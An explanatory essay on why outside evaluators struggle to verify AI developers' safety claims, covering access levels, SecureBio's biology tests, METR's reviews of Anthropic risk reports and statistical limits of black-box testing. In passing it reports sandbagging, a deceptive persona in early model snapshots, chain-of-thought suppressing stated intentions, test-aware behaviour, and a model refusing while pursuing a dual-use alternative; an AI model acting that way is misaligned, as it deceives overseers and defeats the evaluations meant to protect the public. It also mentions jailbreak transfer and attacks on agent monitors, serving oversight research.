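# Why outside evaluators struggle to verify what AI developers know, and how this rewards optimising for measurable proxies

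## What outside evaluators do and what they are given

Third-party evaluators are bodies outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety claims. The developer, which trains the model and holds its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training data and internal records, knows far more about the model than any evaluator does. It also largely decides what the evaluator may see and for how long. Governments, customers and insurers still rely on the results because few of them could test a model themselves. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. How much an evaluator can verify depends on its access. When access is limited, a developer may have reason to work on the few things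 outsiders can measure and neglect the rest.

A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a well-documented example of outside evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models know about biology and how far they could help someone misuse it, had access to two pre-release versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters that normally block hazardous biological requests turned off. Its staff ran question sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work. The newer version scored 52.0%, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test. The staff also gave the model longer computer tasks, such as a nine-step protein-design project, and three biologists with doctorates spent a total of about 22 hours in open conversation with the two versions.

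SecureBio then published a report in which it concluded that the model's potential to help expert actors plan something dangerous remained a critical concern. It also stated that its team had not systematically tried to jailbreak the model (get past its refusals with crafted prompts). Under its standing rules, SecureBio sends the developer a draft before publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but gives it no authority to remove unfavourable results.

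The evaluator's findings depended on the access it received. GPT-5.5 declined so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remainder, because refusing a task may produce the same score as being unable to do it. Two months later, OpenAI gave SecureBio broader access. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the version OpenAI meant to launch and a "railfree" variant, which lacks the tendency to refuse that developers train into their models. One task was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening DNA suppliers use. The launch version refused outright, but the railfree variant found a known, if inconvenient, way past a commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. SecureBio would have learned nothing about this ability from the launch version alone. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work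 of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training.

Removing safeguards also limits what an evaluator can measure. With the filters off, SecureBio could not tell how often GPT-5.5 would refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals only after the model's limited release, and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models. A full assessment therefore requires testing several configurations of the same model, and each takes time.

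Evaluators often lack time. NPR reported, citing SecureBio's disclosure, that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and then got four. Under the AEF-1 standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

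### Measuring, checking and auditing

People use "evaluation" loosely for three tasks that need different evidence. One is measuring capabilities, which SecureBio did in its week with GPT-5.5. Evaluators give the model tasks and record how well it does them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls the result a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, a fair word because the next update may change them.

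Checking a developer's claim is a narrower job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this verification and gives the example of confirming a developer's figure for the computing power used in a training run. The nonprofit METR did a check of this kind on Anthropic's pilot report about the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might sabotage the work people gave them. METR reviewed the company's method and evidence, including test results and descriptions of safeguards, to judge whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. Such checks are uncommon, partly, according to Brundage and colleagues, because some claims, such as vague descriptions of safeguards, are not specific enough to confirm.

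In an audit, an outside evaluator uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. An audit of the whole organisation also covers who can stop a release, how well the company protects its model weights and what it does with models that it uses only internally. Testing a public model, however extensively, would not answer these questions. Brundage and colleagues wrote that full audits of this kind did not yet exist for the most advanced AI, and that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture.

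Developers accept the case for outside testing in general terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, says the benefits include confirming safety claims, using independent methods and adding expertise. But it says only that outside assessments "can" do this "in appropriate contexts", which leaves the choice with the companies.

### Kinds of access

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 test was close to this, with the filters off. A railfree variant widens what an evaluator can learn from the answers without revealing how the model arrives at them. (Brundage and colleagues class such variants with documents and training data, as something extra that the developer hands over.)

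White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's weights and internal computations, and retrain the model. An evaluator with the weights doesn't need to ask for a version without guardrails, because it can try to train the refusals away itself. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, so anyone with the hardware can do this with that model. Developers of most leading models keep the weights private. Access between black-box and white-box is often called grey-box access. It lets the evaluator see some intermediate material, such as the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer.

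Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data, internal test results, incident records and conversations with staff. METR's review of the Anthropic sabotage report depended on it. Evaluators can use this access to learn about the company as well as the model. White-box access is no substitute, because even a model's full weights contain no record of an engineer's warning that a manager overruled.

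### Who the evaluators are

NPR quotes an estimate that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is among the best known. Beth Barnes started it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral body should develop such tests. When TIME profiled METR in March 2024, it had 20 employees. It had first tested whether a model could earn money and copy itself across the internet, and had then moved on to testing whether models could carry out long tasks without supervision. Its staff gave a model every advantage they could, including extra training, so that a failure would suggest the model lacked the ability being tested.

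Apollo Research, also a nonprofit in the period that Brundage and colleagues describe, focuses on deception by models. SecureBio covers biology. Among commercial firms, Irregular has tested OpenAI models for hacking ability, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs specialise in breaking safeguards. Governments run their own evaluators, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their pre-release tests have found problems that developers then fixed, which is some of the better evidence that outside testing helps in practice.

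Evaluators can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by an international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no published record of it running a model. Drawing on work on access, Adan and colleagues add a more general point that an evaluator may be free to design a test however it likes and still be unable to examine many safety properties, because it has only the model's answers to work with.

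### The usual terms

Brundage and colleagues provide the fullest survey of what evaluators receive, as of the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any paying user. A few got access before launch, rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and their testing time often shrank to days. Evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained the model. The deepest arrangements that Brundage and colleagues knew of, with government institutes, METR and Apollo Research, consisted of black-box testing, some model versions that did not refuse requests, some chain-of-thought text, a limited set of internal documents, private assurances from the company on particular points and one staff interview.

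Developers and evaluators almost always worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Regulators and the public could rarely see what these contracts allowed the evaluator to test or publish. When developers release a model, they issue a system card, a document on tests and safety findings. Some cards mentioned outside testers without naming them or explaining what they had done. Google DeepMind often referred to outside assessment but did not identify the assessors.

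Where the survey's authors had no published source, they relied on their own experience. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations, so they know the contracts first-hand but would also benefit from better terms. NPR's reporting nine months later supports the survey but is not fully independent of it, because Conrad Stosz, who told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall", is one of the survey's co-authors. The disclosure about Astra is firmer evidence because it gives numbers for a particular test. Some developers have also moved towards giving evaluators more access. One example is the railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is the partnership Anthropic announced in September 2026 with embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the company with access close to an employee's.

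### Hidden facts, hidden action and proxies

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one party to a deal knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe or check. The asymmetry can involve hidden facts, such as the faults that a used car's seller knows about and the buyer cannot see, or hidden action, such as how carefully an insured driver drives when the insurer cannot watch. An AI developer has both kinds of advantage over an outside evaluator. It knows more about what its model can do once it no longer refuses requests, which is a hidden fact, and about how much care the company took, which is hidden action. That care includes how long its staff searched for failures and whether they stopped because the launch date had arrived.

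The distinction matters because evaluators need different kinds of access for each. More thorough testing of a model can uncover hidden facts, but it tells an evaluator little about the developer's care, since a careless developer may get lucky and a careful one may miss something. To judge care, an evaluator needs access to records and people. Brundage and colleagues also see a market problem: cautious developers bear the cost of their caution, while less cautious ones can make much the same claims for less money.

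Developers themselves do not know some of what outsiders would like to know. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Developers face this difficulty too. Better access would let evaluators learn what the developer knows, but would not by itself fill these gaps.

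A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of one they cannot measure directly. A virology score is a proxy for how much help a model would give someone trying to make a weapon, and the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses is a proxy for how safe it is to release. In the GPT-5.5 test, the model stated a refusal in every run of the planning step of the protein-design project, so a count of refusals would have given it a perfect score. But in many of those runs it went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original, dual-use goal.

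Nothing suggests that OpenAI intended this, and without intent it would not be gaming in the ordinary sense of the word. Gaming means raising a proxy in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, the thing it stands for. Training a model on the questions of a test meant to measure its general ability would be a clear example. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some questions entirely private and comparing scores on these with scores on the rest. It also gives developers only summary results, so that they cannot work on individual items. The general principle, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes a worse guide once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy.

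Developers know things about their models and their own conduct that outsiders do not. Outsiders can check only some of these things, largely on the developer's terms, so they judge developers by the scores, refusal rates and published documents they can see. A developer then gains by improving these whether or not its models become safer, and may put some of its effort into doing so. The evidence on access supports the earlier steps of this argument well, but the claim about where developers put their effort is a prediction about how companies behave. Poor or misleading figures do not establish it, because honest mistakes and ignorance can also produce them.

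## What a developer knows that an evaluator does not

A developer's advantage over an outside evaluator lies mostly in what its staff remember and in records the evaluator never sees, such as training logs, test results and incident reports. METR's work on Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026 shows this advantage in unusual detail. METR examined the company several times, with very different amounts of access, and published accounts of much of what it asked for and received.

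### Kinds of private knowledge

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to ship. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR later learned of Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in August–September and September–October. An unreleased model can misbehave on the company's own computers or help to build its successor before any outsider has tested it.

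Developers also know what they trained a model on and which outputs they rewarded. Training scores a model's outputs, which makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic how much training pressure could have affected the model's chain of thought. The answer affects how an evaluator should read that text, because if training penalised a model for writing down bad intentions, a transcript without them may mean that the model has none, or only that it has stopped writing them down.

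The same review also covers Anthropic's argument that it had trained Claude Opus 4 so heavily for reliable performance that the model would find it hard to "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it could. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't described this training, which would do less to prevent sandbagging on long tasks if it consisted mostly of short ones. An evaluator can't find out which tasks the training used by prompting the model.

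Internal test results are another kind of private knowledge. Anthropic gave METR samples of the raw data behind its published alignment tests, which look for signs that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also shared the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below its own threshold for dangerous autonomy. A reviewer who sees only a summary can check whether it is internally consistent, but needs the raw data to check whether it is fair.

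A low score means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to get a high one. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR pointed out that the system card had no results from very expensive set-ups, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts by the model. It thought that more elaborate set-ups could plausibly make Opus 4 reliable at many software tasks of an hour or longer, though it didn't think this would make sabotage likely, largely because such set-ups cost too much to be practical. The developer knows how much elicitation its staff did and what they left untried, but an outsider knows only as much of this as the company chose to write down.

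Past incidents can change how a model's present good behaviour should be interpreted. METR asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" that staff had seen in early snapshots of the model, including what they had done about it and whether it had worked. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes internal incidents among the main things the public needs evidence about, along with the possibility that training has suppressed signs of something worse.

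The developer also knows how its own staff use the models, which affects how much damage a model could do and how quickly the next one will arrive. Outsiders can sometimes infer a surprising amount about this from one published number. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR put this figure into several standard economic models and wrote that all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the total output of an Anthropic researcher (Kwa, 2026).

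His calculation assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. Kwa gave reasons to doubt this, and Anthropic's internal data could show whether at least some of them hold. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling a researcher's output doesn't double the pace of research, because experiments also need computing power.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

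In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, by which it meant autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and a critique of it by a separate Anthropic team. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on. It followed up on some of Anthropic's answers in writing and in interviews, but could not publish the responses to the checklist.

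The exchange improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without needing to write it out, so Anthropic's tests might miss it.

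METR defended Anthropic's redactions, which were fairly small. They covered technical details of how the company filtered data, trained its models and changed them between generations, and Anthropic marked each one in the public text. The only two that METR found mattered to its assessment were an estimate of the increase in effective computation used to train Opus 4 and the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared the estimate, and it added some details about Opus 4.1.

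METR acknowledged how much it had taken on trust. It expected verification to become more important over time, and said that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review, because Anthropic supplied the documents, filled in the checklist and provided the people to interview. METR therefore had few independent ways to test an answer about, for example, whistleblowing. It reported no sign that Anthropic had misled it, but a review like this is much better at finding weak arguments and honest mistakes than at finding lies.

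METR used much the same procedure in March 2026 for a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again worked from an unredacted text, which included five passages that Anthropic had kept from the public (METR, 2026). METR thought Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly.

In May, METR was harsher about a section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger that AI might automate research and development. Anthropic argued there that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any weaker model of its own, automating research in any field was very low. The argument relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, which METR thought was little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions with badly calibrated guesses.

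Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey had 16 people, so one answer was about 6% of the total, and a reader who had only the summary could hardly have noticed the error. If a "no" meant that the model could not do a researcher's work, as it probably did, the error favoured the company's conclusion. METR called it a miscount and did not accuse anyone of doing it deliberately, and carelessness is enough to explain it.

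METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from Opus 4.6 if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and no one had publicly reported it automating one. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but the more useful finding is that its evidence did not show this.

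A company can also withhold evidence without a redaction to show readers that something is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the changes that Anthropic planned to make in response to the criticism. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redactions, but its argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster progress. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

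One of METR's objections in May was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could speed up research a great deal before it could automate all of the work, and that might be dangerous too. METR spent much of the following autumn trying to measure the speed-up.

### From one model to the whole company

METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, according to the list of posts in its *Updates*. Such an evaluation covers one model that the developer has decided to sell. However well METR did it, it could not show how good Model 2 was or whether each new model was arriving sooner than the one before.

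METR was already looking into those questions by other means. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently it trained its models, figures for computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, staff surveys, counts of code, and internal documents about research that models had done on their own. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times. It believed the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely were the company's best-informed people on the subject.

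The interviews had a wide but predefined scope that left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to hand over information. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received a chance to use the unreleased models. It therefore knew how the newest models had scored but had not tried them.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR presented this estimate as subjective, and those staff would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The team still disagreed substantially after seeing the evidence, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

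The benchmark evidence comes from AECI, which combines many tests into one score and is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In other words, the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, according to a passage of the report quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

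The interval understates the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic had barely sped up. METR's judgement of "about twice" therefore rests partly on other evidence, much of which the public cannot see.

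Unreleased models changed the estimate. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and had otherwise kept to its old rate. He puts the estimate at about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card and about 1.9 once it includes the newer internal models. That difference is well within the margin of error. The change in the trend's shape is more important, because several more models above the old line make a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump.

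METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments. It found no evidence of significant ones, but said its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it wasn't confident in its final view. If METR had stopped a few weeks earlier, it might well have published a different conclusion, even though its access was already far better than most evaluators ever get.

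### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The doubling is an estimate of acceleration from all causes. Anthropic could have been improving its models faster because AI was helping its researchers, or because it had hired more of them, bought more computing power or found better methods. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase.

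METR's subjective estimate of AI's share was about 80%, according to Brinsa. If the rate of improvement doubled and the causes simply add up, AI would add 0.8 times the old rate and everything else 0.2 times. This split is rough because the causes probably interact. For example, new staff with good AI tools may achieve more than they would without them.

The interviewees gave differing accounts. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double the estimate they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

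METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People used emoji votes to rate their own speed at their own tasks. A researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still wait just as long for computers to run them. Oddly, the number readers are most likely to notice comes from the weakest evidence, while some of the better evidence is redacted.

METR gave reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. AECI consists of tasks with answers that a grader can check, so progress on open-ended work may be slower. Anthropic's early progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

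### The "factor of 2" in public and in private

Outsiders can rarely compare what a company publishes about its models with what it writes for a smaller audience. METR could, because it reviewed both a public and a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic said AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

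METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public quotation is better supported than the private one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described the public claim in similar terms on the day Anthropic published the report. The private wording comes second-hand from Brinsa, a consultant, but his account fits METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The Associated Press quoted that finding in a story that ETV Bharat ran as *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

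If Brinsa has the wording right, Anthropic didn't state anything false, since a central estimate just below two is not yet two. But "not yet" would also be true of an estimate of 1.3, and most readers would take it to mean that the company had ruled out a doubling, when in private it considered one plausible. A company can leave a misleading impression this way by choosing which of its true beliefs to publish. A more innocent reading is that Anthropic preferred to be cautious in public about a number it thought was probably too high.

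A doubling matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in November that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold.

METR's November estimate doesn't show that the August claim was wrong. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web, while METR's estimate is for October. Anthropic's August figure also measures how much AI was speeding up its research, whereas METR's "about twice" measures total improvement from all causes. The fair comparison is between the two versions of the August report, and there METR's criticism seems right. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of AI companies, still credited Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* with disclosing a good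 deal that it didn't have to.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on its autumn assessment. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on what was missing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR described some of it in general terms, in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

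The redactions to the 2025 sabotage report had been minor by comparison. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies including Anthropic, METR had also stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. METR could not give readers that assurance in November.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the decision on the day the report came out. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were withheld because they were commercially sensitive and because an exact account of what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing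 the pros and cons.

METR said the same day that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. It recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. In 2025, by contrast, it had checked the redactions against set criteria and called them justified on balance.

McCandlish's second reason is a serious one, because publishing a technique that really does double the pace of AI development could be dangerous. But the same argument would justify withholding almost any informative fact about how the company works, and readers can't tell which redactions keep a dangerous technique secret and which mainly protect a competitive position. METR's staff have seen the redacted passages and can judge this better. Everyone else has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR takes no payment for this work, but other scientists still can't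 check the result.

### What Anthropic did not know

In several cases, Anthropic seems not to have had the answers that METR had to guess at.

In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that those classifiers did not run on traffic from the company's contractors until April 2026, with a headline figure of 133 million chats. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. The length of the gap suggests that its staff hadn't noticed. If so, for about 11 months they would have given an evaluator a sincere but wrong answer about whether the safeguard was working everywhere, and a checklist like METR's would not have caught the problem.

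An outsider can sometimes find what insiders have missed. In early 2026 Anthropic gave a METR staff member access and permission to attack some of the systems it had built and relied on to monitor and secure the AI agents it uses internally. The staff member spent three weeks doing so and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

Tests can also stop being informative for the developer. Anthropic lowered its confidence in parts of its August risk assessment because its models were approaching the maximum score on some of its tests. Near the maximum, a test no longer distinguishes a capable model from a much more capable one. Anthropic can see this problem sooner than outsiders and build harder tests, but in the meantime it doesn't have the correct scores either.

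Anthropic's staff had the internal data but still did not agree on how much of the speed-up in research came from AI. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reported that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to fit it together. McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, had reached many of the same conclusions as METR, and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

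## What can be learned from a model's answers alone

Most evaluators cannot read a developer's training logs or interview its staff, so they have to work out how a model will behave from a sample of its answers. The evaluator chooses inputs, samples one or more outputs for each, scores the outputs, and generalises from the scores to everything people will later ask the model. Each step can introduce errors. The inputs may leave out the requests that matter, a single sample may miss an answer that the model gives one time in fifty, and the scorer, which is often another AI model, may mark a harmful answer as harmless. Generalising is the hardest step to check because it concerns inputs that nobody has tried.

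### What a clean test rules out

If an evaluator runs n independent trials on inputs that resemble real ones and sees no failures, they can calculate an upper limit on the model's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

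After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A model that answers 100 million queries a day could fail 30,000 times a day without exceeding that bound. The true rate may be zero, but the evaluator cannot tell. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 300 million such trials.

The calculation also assumes a perfect scorer and independent trials. If the scorer catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles. If an evaluator samples 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, the 10,000 answers are not independent trials. The evaluator learns a lot about how the model answers those prompts, but much less about how it will answer the prompts other people write.

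Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast the risk of bad answers across many more queries. They point out that typical test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. This probability can be above zero even when the first answer is a refusal. If each probability p is converted to a score, −log(−log p), then among the riskiest queries the logarithm of the share above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extended it to a much larger number of queries.

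Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts give useful warning of failures nobody has seen yet, though a factor of ten is a wide margin. The method is also easier with more than black-box access. In most of their experiments, the researchers read the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words. An evaluator who sees only finished answers would have to repeat each query many times to get a similar estimate.

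### When real use differs from the test

Both the forecasts and the rule of three assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow, but whose owner drives it through snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, a chatbot test with few abusive messages reveals little about a service whose users are often abusive.

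If a share ε of test inputs trigger a failure, the chance that m random tests include no trigger is (1 − ε)^m. Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but 1 in 100 real ones, and the model fails on all of them. After 10,000 tests, there is about a 90% chance that the evaluator has seen no failures and reports an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. The real rate is 1%, which is a million failures a day if the model handles 100 million queries. The evaluator would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

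Better analysis of the same results would not help. Srivastava proves that, for at least some models, any estimate of the real risk has an expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where L is how much worse the model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, this minimum error is about 0.23 percentage points, more than seven times the upper bound the evaluator reported.

The proof comes from a single-author preprint and describes the worst case for an evaluator who draws inputs at random. An evaluator who thinks of snow can test the car in snow, but they have to know or guess what real use looks like, because the test results don't contain that information. The same mismatch between testing and real use would arise if a model behaved differently when it recognised a test, or if the developer supplied a different model from the one it sells.

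Developers have a much better view of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and for GPT-5.4 they made their forecasts without knowing the outcomes. An outside evaluator has no comparable set of conversations unless OpenAI provides one. Even this sample left out business customers, the coding tool Codex and all conversations with attached files, so it is a poor guide to how a model behaves as a coding agent.

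### Capability scores as lower bounds

Tests of what a model can do have the opposite limitation. One success shows that the model has an ability, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks it or that the evaluator did not find the right prompt, tool or extra training. A capability score is therefore a lower bound, and how close it is to the model's true ability depends on how well the evaluator elicited that ability.

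An evaluator can't establish an upper bound on a model's ability by repeating the same test. A thousand failures with one prompt reveal little about what would happen with a better one. Even with the same prompt, a short test can miss an ability. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will see only failures about 90% of the time. A user who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and only has to recognise it.

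Further training can raise the bound more than better prompts can. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) explains that developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but retraining on a small number of examples can bring them back. The developer is better placed to test this because it has the weights, as well as working training code and settings that its staff may have spent weeks or months getting right. An outsider would have to start from scratch, which is hardly possible in the four working days that SecureBio got for GPT-6 Astra. The developer can also build the version of the model that an evaluator needs, as OpenAI did with the railfree GPT-5.6 Sol.

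### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. The most basic is that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Evaluators use rules of thumb to choose which inputs to test, and they miss jailbreaks and other failures that typical test sets do not contain. No finite number of queries can guarantee safety without further assumptions, such as that tests resemble real use.

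An evaluator who has a model's weights can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer, and search in that direction. Outsiders who lack the weights can sometimes benefit from this method by using it on another model. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on models with public weights and then found that they also worked on the private ones.

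Black-box access also prevents an evaluator from studying the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Documents about how the developer built and deployed the system could show which. An evaluator with access to the training data could check whether it included the test questions.

Results can be misleading because they depend on which inputs the evaluator chose. A model may pass a simple discrimination test even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer that knows the test can change the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the fault. Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views, as an example of what white-box access could add. An evaluator with black-box access can only collect conversations in which the model did not pander, while one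 with white-box access could check whether the model's internal states contain any information about the user's politics. If no classifier can extract this information, the model probably isn't using it.

The other two limits concern explanation and repair. A model's explanations of its decisions often do not match the computation behind them, while white-box tools can trace a decision back to particular parts of the input. Evaluators who have only a model's answers can do little about a fault except suggest that the developer train the model on the examples it got wrong. If they also have the training data, they can sometimes find the cause. Researchers have found child-abuse material in widely used training sets this way.

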